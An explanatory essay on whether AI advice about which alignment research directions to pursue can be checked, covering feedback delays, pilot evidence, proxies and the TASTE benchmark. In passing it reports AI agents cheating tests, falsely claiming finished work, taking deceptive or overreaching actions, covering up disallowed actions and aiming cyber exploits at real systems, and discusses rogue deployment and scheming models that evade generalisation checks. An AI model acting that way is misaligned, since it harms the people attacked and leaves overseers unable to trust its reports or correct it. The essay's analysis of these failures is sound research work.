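# AI advice on which alignment research to pursue, when the advice cannot be checked

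## What choosing a research agenda involves and how much of it AI systems do

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The field has more ideas than it has the people, computing power and time to explore, so every group has to choose which research directions to pursue and what share of its resources to give each one. These choices make up the group's research agenda. A research direction is a line of work that takes many projects and usually years, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

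So far, people have chosen which alignment research to pursue. AI systems now do a large part of the research itself, and they may also come to advise a research group on which directions deserve more effort and which to drop. Such advice would be hard to use because years can pass before anyone learns whether it was good. If the group drops a direction because of the advice, people might never find out.

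### A change of direction at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026 the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described how its priorities had changed (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team's main work had been a long-term agenda to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to support behaviour. Over the preceding year the team had stopped giving this agenda priority and turned towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new directions that describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

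Lindsey gives several reasons. The first is that developers monitor their models mostly by reading what the models write, including their written reasoning, and this works less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly therefore became more urgent. The second reason is a run of incidents in which Claude and other systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also cites the difficulty of giving a complete account of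 a model's mechanisms.

Most of these reasons concern what the company urgently needs over the next year or two, and have little bearing on whether full decomposition would eventually have worked. The difficulty is more direct evidence against the old agenda, but one would expect slow progress whether the agenda was a dead end or a hard problem that needed more time.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly, with progress measured on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for what the team cares about but cannot measure. The agreement between two leading teams is some evidence that their conclusion is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than if they had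 reached it independently, because both work on similar models under similar pressures.

### From the next step to the whole budget

Choosing a research agenda is the highest-level decision researchers make, above the lower-level ones they make all day. The levels differ most in their feedback loops, meaning how researchers get evidence on whether a decision was right and how long that takes.

| Decision | Example | Rough wait for evidence |
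|---|---|---|
| Next step in a working session | Which setting to test while looking for the cause of a crash | Minutes to hours |
| Next experiment | Which of several hypotheses to test first | Hours to weeks |
| Project proposal | Whether to build an automated system that looks for holes in a model's safeguards | Months |
| Research direction | Whether to pursue the complete decomposition of neural networks | Years |
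| Division of resources across directions | How many people and how much computing power interpretability gets, compared with other work | Years, with no evidence on the divisions that nobody tried |

These waits are order-of-magnitude estimates, and particular cases fall outside them. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives an example of the shortest waits, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little guidance. In about two hours, Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. It could check each guess almost immediately by seeing whether the crash recurred.

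For a project the wait is longer, even when everything goes well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of getting there by 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting the goal, having compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This is about as favourable as the project rung gets, since Anthropic had defined success in advance and had a ready comparison group. Even so, the comparison shows only whether the project worked, not whether automated jailbreak-hunting was the best use of those months, which is a question for a higher rung.

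Research directions seldom have an agreed test of success, let alone a date for it. The interpretability team's choice of a 6 to 18 month horizon can be seen as a choice about feedback as much as about topic, since the team moved towards work whose value it could find out sooner.

At the highest level, where a lab divides its resources between AI development and safety research, even describing the current split takes some care. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates computing power. The figures on this split cover a single week in July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of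 the computing does not directly show how much effort it gets. Comparing the returns on the two kinds of work will be harder than comparing these inputs.

Researchers can decide to abandon something at any level, but the decision is harder to reverse at higher levels. A researcher who drops one line of debugging can pick it up again the same afternoon. When a group drops a research direction, its people move to other work, its tools go out of date, and nobody collects the evidence that might have shown the decision to be a mistake.

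Researchers call the skill behind these choices research taste. It means being good at choosing problems and experiments before the results are in, and at interpreting the results afterwards. Anthropic also includes knowing when an approach is a dead end. For lower-level choices, an adviser soon shows its taste by building up a track record, a scored history of past decisions or predictions. If it states probabilities, others can check its calibration, that is, whether the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For higher-level choices there is little track record, so anyone who wants to rely on an AI adviser needs other reasons to. One possible reason is corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept and support correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. People could at least correct a corrigible adviser that gave bad advice, if somebody noticed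 the advice was bad.

### Executing, proposing and deciding

How much of this work AI systems already do depends heavily on which part one counts. Anthropic compares the work to a career in which junior staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on.

Execution is the part of research that people have delegated most to AI systems. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. The company tests every model it releases by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four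 to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. People had also fixed the test's goal and measure of success beforehand, and both are missing when someone chooses a research direction.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. On 6 September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, that figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents but doesn't measure how many researchers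 they could replace. The agents also need a good deal of steering. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has studied systems from several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR was investigating whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but its findings on capability are also relevant to choosing research agendas. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts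 days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgment. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. The companies could redact material and withdraw from the exercise without announcement, so the absence of a problem from the report is limited reassurance.

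AI systems have started proposing research more recently. Anthropic has run a project in which Claude-based agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. It has also tested whether Claude can suggest a better next step than a researcher who is about to take a detour. Anthropic reports that employees who work with capable models now produce far more new ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. It connects this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If agents can generate and run experiments quickly, choosing among those experiments starts to limit the pace of research.

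Anthropic and OpenAI agree that people still make the decisions. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced between January and August 2026 into six phases of AI research and development defined by the research group Epoch AI. The "Decide" phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output throughout the period.

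That is only partly reassuring, because the measure is the volume of text, and advice can be very short. When a manager asks a model whether to wind down a project and follows the answer, the exchange adds almost nothing to the total, and the manager has still formally made the decision. A count of text cannot show how often this happens.

Anthropic's best-known figure is its estimate that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement)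 to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work reached the level of collaboration or higher, and none reached full autonomy. Claude can lead a task that somebody else selected, so the figure is not a share of decisions and could be high even if people chose every project.

Another concern is that Claude models grade Claude's contribution. Asking staff instead also has problems. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. An index built from task records avoids some of these problems but relies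 on a model as judge. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which would help.

METR has already done something close to this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the main estimates. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot recalculate these estimates because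 Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

These estimates don't measure who picks the research directions, since a laboratory could speed up just as much if people chose every project and agents ran them all. The acceleration still matters here because agents finish the lower-level work sooner, so the people making the higher-level decisions have more choices to make each month.

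It is unclear whether people will remain the only ones making the higher-level research decisions. Anthropic says that more computing power and data might not be able to produce a great researcher's judgment. It also suggests that AI systems could acquire research taste as they did the ability to explain jokes, which they lacked for a time and then became good at. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also do safety and alignment research.

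## Why the choice cannot be checked when it is made

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a research group wind down one direction and move its people to another. The group can debate the recommendation and check some of its facts, but it has to act before it can find out whether the advice is good. There are several reasons for this, and addressing one would leave the others in place.

### Delay and the missing comparison

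The most obvious obstacle is that evidence on a research direction usually takes years to arrive, and in the meantime the group has to hire people and buy computing power. This delay also makes the adviser harder to improve. Developers could in principle train a model on how its past recommendations turned out, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that such outcomes are few and slow to collect. By the time they came in, the group would probably be taking advice from a much newer model, and the old model's results would be only weak evidence about the new one.

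Even a group willing to wait years for results would have nothing to compare them with. A group that funds interpretability for five years learns what that work produced, but not what the same people would have produced if they had worked on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Debate might have gone better even if the interpretability work succeeds, or worse even if it fails.

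Researchers can make this comparison when the work is short and can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude-based agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. The agents could train a model for about half an hour on one GPU and then score it on safety benchmarks. For seven of the ten problems, the researchers launched 30 runs that each started from an experienced human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and they reached similar scores.

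That is direct evidence about who should pick the starting direction for problems of this kind. Getting the same evidence about a five-year agenda would require many copies of the same research group and a final score that everybody accepted. Comparing laboratories that made different choices is a poor substitute, because they also differ in staff, models and money. Laboratories also sometimes make the same choice. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned away from full reverse-engineering within about a year of each other, which leaves fewer people producing the results that could show whether both teams were wrong.

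### How little a pilot can show

Running a small pilot before committing to a research direction helps a group less than one might expect, because pilots often look encouraging even in directions that turn out to be unproductive.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a direction has a 20% chance of paying off. Good directions produce an encouraging pilot 60% of the time, and dead ends do so 45% of the time. Out of 100 such directions, 20 are good and 12 of those have encouraging pilots. The other 80 are dead ends, and 36 of those have encouraging pilots too. So 48 pilots look encouraging and only 12 of them belong to good directions. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

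P(good | encouraging) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 25%

One encouraging pilot has raised the group's probability only from 20% to 25%. Each further encouraging pilot multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.45, or four thirds, so a second raises the probability to about 31%, and it takes five in a row, counting the first, to get past 50%. This assumes that the pilots are independent. If the second pilot uses the same models and metric as the first, whatever made the first misleading will probably affect the second as well. In the extreme case, the second pilot adds no information and the probability stays at 25%.

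The strength of the evidence from a pilot depends on the ratio between the two rates. If dead ends produced encouraging pilots only 5% of the time, a single encouraging pilot would raise the group's confidence from 20% to 75%. An engineer who fixes a crash and sees it stop is in a similar position, because a wrong fix would rarely make the crash go away.

Anthropic has had an encouraging small result that didn't carry over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct answers to learn from. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The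 agents reached 0.97 after five days. The researchers then took one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. (A shorter account of the study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes this as the agents' most effective method, but going by the scores in the longer report it wasn't.)

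The failed transfer is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault was theirs, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. If they had needed to decide that week whether to continue, they would have had trouble telling whether the method was bad or they just hadn't got it to work yet.

### Directions dropped by mistake

In the invented example, 8 of the 20 good directions have discouraging pilots, and so do 44 of the 80 dead ends. A group that dropped all 52 would be correct in about 85% of cases, but it would also drop 40% of the good directions and have no way of knowing which ones they were.

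Funding a dead end is a much easier mistake to notice than dropping research that would have succeeded. A group that funds a dead end usually notices eventually, after losing some years of work. If it drops an idea that would have succeeded, no results will reveal the mistake unless someone else pursues the idea. An adviser that is too quick to call things dead ends would therefore look better than it is, because most of its errors would go unnoticed. Training it on its known mistakes could make it even more pessimistic, because nearly all of those would be cases where it had been too optimistic. Human research leaders face the same problem.

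A little evidence suggests that researchers dismiss good ideas. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is an informal remark, and they don't count how often their expectations were right or wrong, but it fits Anthropic's suggestion that agents running many cheap experiments could succeed where skilled researchers would have given up. The researchers discovered their mistakes only because trying an idea was cheap. An hour of an agent's work cost about $22, and a server returned a score for each attempt. Nobody can test in this way whether the pessimists are right about completely decomposing a neural network.

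### Proxies for a target that moves

Alignment research is ultimately about how future systems will behave, including in situations where misbehaviour would do serious harm. Researchers can't put a powerful system in such a situation to see what happens, so even when results arrive, they come from proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. In the weak-to-strong study, the weak model stands in for humans and the strong one for an AI system much smarter than they are. A method can do well in this setup by exploiting something peculiar to the two small models, and Wen and colleagues think their agents' methods tend to do that.

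Choosing better proxies helps. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised against a single benchmark got results that didn't generalise, while agents that optimised against three to five at once found methods that also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. But even a reasonable measurement can miss a lot. In the same study, the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. All ten methods they reported passed this check, yet all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. With 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

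In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful about measurement and argues that researchers have made progress measurable in many areas. They can score weak-to-strong methods by the performance gap recovered, and released models by automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. These measures help a group see whether a direction is advancing, but they help less with choosing between directions, because nobody knows how much improvement on one measure is worth a given improvement on another.

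The problems that most need research can also change while the research is under way. Early in 2025, models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying. Leike recalls becoming nervous about this and writing an internal memo. By the end of the year, simple changes to training had greatly improved the audit results, and Leike writes that the memo "didn't age well". In 2026, models attacked real systems in the incidents described above, which helped to change the interpretability team's priorities. Someone ranking research directions at each of these three points could have reached quite different answers without any error of reasoning.

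Advances in model capability sometimes make a research direction easier to test. Carlsmith notes that as models became more capable, researchers could test ideas about deceptive models that had previously been only theory. A direction may therefore look unproductive in a given year because the models needed to test it don't exist yet, which makes lack of progress an even weaker reason to drop it.

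### Why errors can last without sabotage

An adviser can be perfectly honest and still be impossible to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even honest AI systems are likely to make mistakes that people won't catch. They deliberately set aside scheming, in which a system strategically pursues a hidden objective.

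Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. The troublesome cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

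Their main example is the judgment that a new AI system is safe enough to deploy, which involves weighing a lot of imperfect evidence. Choosing an agenda comes up only in a footnote, which lists "steering a body of research" as another important task of this kind. This steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

The classification seems right, but it needs some defense, because people's errors on a hard-to-check judgment could be random rather than systematic. Bowkis and colleagues point to cases in the history of science where whole fields rejected well-supported ideas or spent enormous effort on unproductive ones. Researchers also get little correction when they wrongly drop a direction, because the mistake is invisible, and this is another reason to expect their errors to lean consistently one way.

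If human judgment about research directions is consistently biased, training can pass the bias on to an AI adviser. Developers train models partly on human approval. Models therefore learn people's consistent mistakes as well as their good judgment, and the errors that survive training are mostly the ones that reviewers don't notice. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly argues that training on human feedback fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see, even when the model is fairly weak. An adviser trained on researchers' ratings of proposals could become very good at recommending directions that sound promising to researchers, even without any intention to mislead them.

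Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to think that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. AI systems can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Agents can also produce more research than people can review carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy adds little.

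The paper also quotes figures from developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will present failed work as successful, but not that such errors escape notice, since the developers evidently caught these. The claim about undetected errors rests more on argument than on measurement, perhaps unavoidably, because undetected errors are hard to measure.

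In one sketch of a later stage of automation, AI agents invent new lines of research and new metrics and propose directions within them, while people review the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with its grants. People still control the budget, but nearly everything they know about how to spend it comes from the agents. If an agent's metric has a flaw, all later research that optimises for that metric inherits the flaw.

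Researchers in other sciences have often recovered from bad judgments because they could try again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The mistake did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction. If they wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, a developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

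Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, disagrees. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some support for this view, counting it as good news that developers can still improve alignment even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably and at scale.

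Whether later failures will expose a bad choice of research direction depends on what the direction is for. If it is meant to fix problems in current models, developers will keep releasing models, some will misbehave, and the failures will show whether the fixes work. The 2026 incidents redirected research in this way. If a direction is meant for systems that can evade oversight or do irreversible damage, smaller failures beforehand may never reveal that people neglected it. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strong for directions of this second kind and much weaker for others. A bad agenda is also less immediately dangerous than a bad decision to deploy, because a group can revise its agenda while it still has time, but the danger is that nothing will prompt the group to do so.

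### Checking the advice and checking the adviser

Carlsmith asks how people can evaluate research. Sometimes they can check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, goes up. In what he calls normal science, researchers interpret experiments, make predictions from their interpretations and test those predictions, often using mathematics. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs help little, so people have to rely on thinking about the question and arguing. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last a very long time.

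Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. Choosing a research agenda is mostly conceptual in this sense. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), from a talk he gave at Anthropic, lists research agendas among its examples of conceptual alignment research, and the essay mentions deciding how to prioritise between empirical projects. So even if a group can test every project on its agenda, it may have no way to test whether it chose the right agenda.

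He also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can learn string theory and read it, or look into the professors who wrote it and how their peers reviewed it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A research group relies heavily on process when it takes advice from a trusted colleague, because it has good reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right. It usually has less evidence of this kind about an AI system.

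Researchers can get some evidence about work they can't check by studying how the system generalises. In Carlsmith's example, they can check a model's answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They train it on the easiest problems and test it on the next level, which gives them some evidence about how it will do on the third. A scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well only where it predicted that people would check. One commenter on the essay argued that the method can also fail without scheming, because a model may have learned to produce work that looks good to people. Such work would pass at the two levels people can judge and go wrong at the third. This objection applies with some force to research advice, because in the short run people can measure little besides whether the advice looks good to experts.

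Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic about automating alignment research. He thinks much of it is normal science and that the conditions for experiments are excellent, because researchers can read and change everything inside a model and repeat experiments quickly. The AI systems he has in mind need to match top human experts, so checking their work would be more like reviewing a peer than judging a superior mind. If AI systems did the empirical work well, people could use it to improve how they evaluate the conceptual work. They could insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method catches them, or have AI systems forecast the future of a simulated society and then run the simulation. These tests could show that an adviser is poor at reasoning about plans, but they would leave open whether success in a simulated society generalises to a real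 research agenda.

Carlsmith is also encouraged by commercial incentives. Companies badly want AI systems that can do science and plan strategy, so he argues that they will work hard on evaluation in general, and that alignment researchers can use the results. The commenters again raised a good objection. A company can let an AI system run a business, wait to see whether it makes money, and reward it accordingly. The company can get useful work this way without learning to judge a plan in advance, which is what a group choosing an alignment agenda needs to do.

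Another objection in the comments is about omissions. A researcher can ask an AI system whether an analysis is missing anything important. If the system names something, the researcher can usually check whether it matters, but an answer that nothing is missing gives the researcher nothing specific to check. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the system isn't scheming, this is no worse than in other fields. He said that a model proposing new neural network designs may also overlook better ones, and that companies will find ways to get good suggestions from it anyway. His critic roughly agreed that the difficulty is general.

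That answers Carlsmith's question of whether alignment is harder to automate than other research. It is less reassuring to someone who has to choose an agenda, because much of that choice is deciding what to leave out. When the adviser omits a direction, it implies that the direction deserves less than the ones on the list. Another commenter suggested a lower standard, that the system should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. A group could test this by having people and AI systems draw up separate lists and comparing them, though the comparison would miss anything that neither had thought of.

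### The parts that a group can check

A recommendation about a research agenda contains several claims, some of them ordinary. Suppose an adviser proposes moving ten people from fully decomposing neural networks to building tools that monitor models in use.

| Claim in the recommendation | How the group can check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition methods miss important behaviour in the newest models | Read the studies and rerun some of the experiments | Whether better methods would succeed |
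| The new tools will need ten people and a stated amount of computing power for a year | Compare the estimate with the costs of similar projects | Whether the result is worth the cost |
| A monitor will catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour within six months | Fix the test and the date beforehand, then wait | Whether it will catch real misbehaviour in later models |
| No other direction deserves the ten people more | Ask other people and other models for alternatives | Directions that nobody proposed |
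| Decomposition would not have paid off | Watch for results from groups that continue with it | Nearly everything, if all of them stop |

Factual premises and cost estimates are worth checking first because the checks are quick and a failure can be decisive, but a pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of an adviser's recommendations are good, and that 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones pass a fact-check. Passing raises the chance that a recommendation is good from 50% to about 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%. Bad advice often contains accurate facts, especially if the adviser learned from people who check facts.

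Near-term milestones are more informative if the group commits to them in advance. Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper describing its method, and fixed the text before any results came in so that nobody could adjust the rationale afterwards. A research group choosing its agenda could likewise record what it expects to see and by when, and which outside results would make it reconsider a direction it has dropped. This takes almost no effort and gives a wrongly dropped direction some chance of being revived, although only if somebody elsewhere works on it.

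Leike suggests another way around the problem: let models try many ideas without much regard for taste, keep the most interesting findings and have the models replicate them. This should work well for experiments that need few resources and are easy to score. Leike adds that alignment researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on taste. That may be true, but choosing an agenda can take an afternoon and commit a team for years.

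Relying on the checkable parts also biases the choice towards directions that produce something measurable sooner. A group that demands milestones every six months will tend to favour directions that can supply them, and some long-term work will lose its funding for this reason alone, whether or not it was likely to succeed. An AI adviser whose developers reward it for meeting milestones would tend to favour the same directions, though each of its recommendations might look well supported.

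## Agreement with expert researchers as a test of AI judgment

Experienced researchers routinely judge research proposals without waiting for results, so one way to test an AI adviser is to compare its judgments with theirs. The researchers and the model each pick the better of two proposals, and the model's score is the share of pairs on which its pick matches the researchers'. Random guessing would score about 50%.

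Testing whether an AI agrees with expert researchers takes months at most. But the test measures expert opinion, which is a proxy for how good the research would turn out to be. The score is meaningful only to the extent that the experts are accurate, and the test can't show how accurate they are.

### How TASTE measures agreement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the first benchmark of this kind for AI safety research. They argue that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Researchers often disagree, so the team looked for cases where they agree.

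The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these proposals to questions that could have motivated them. After discarding the poor questions and adding some of its own, the team had 45. The model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

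Baig and colleagues favoured proposals that resembled the original human ones when filtering, because they had found that resemblance was a useful sign of quality. They acknowledge that this made the proposals less novel. The benchmark therefore probably contains few ideas that the researchers would have found strange, the kind on which an adviser's disagreement could be most valuable. The proposals are also for projects that two people could do in about four months, and the instructions ruled out most interpretability work. Nothing in the benchmark resembles the choice that Anthropic's interpretability team made in 2026.

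Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience evaluated the proposals, with four judging each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Since the two pairs never discussed the question with each other, the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

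| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and that figure comes from just 58 comparisons.

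The recorded discussions help to explain the low agreement. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A short conversation can clear up a misreading, but researchers who disagree about whether a technique will generalise may have to test it.

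For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human would do, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The same proposal scored higher 77% of the time.

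The estimate of human agreement is less reliable than it looks. Four proposals appeared in so many pairs that the team had to choose which pairs to drop, and random choices would have given estimates between 70% and 82%. Without those four proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement is 83%. One of the ten researchers supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

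### How the models scored

The team tested 19 models. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Each score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better.

Even the best score is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically score about 60%. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so the same luck could have affected both.

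Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told to judge the ideas and not how well they answered the question, but the models still tended to favor the more direct answer. On these 18 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it agreed 69% of the time when it could see the questions. Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that future models could close the gap with humans, but agreement on these pairs fell to 61% when the team hid the questions.

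Models also gave novelty less weight than the researchers did. When the team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI-written paper reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. A developer could probably raise a model's score by training it to value novelty more. Whether that would improve its judgment depends on whether the researchers were right to value novelty so much.

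In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. An author replied that a reasoning model should make better use of its thinking time than a simulated discussion would, but accepted that it might be fairer to call the models "worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. The gap between 60% and 77% therefore comes from comparing experts who worked quickly with models that had little chance to look anything up.

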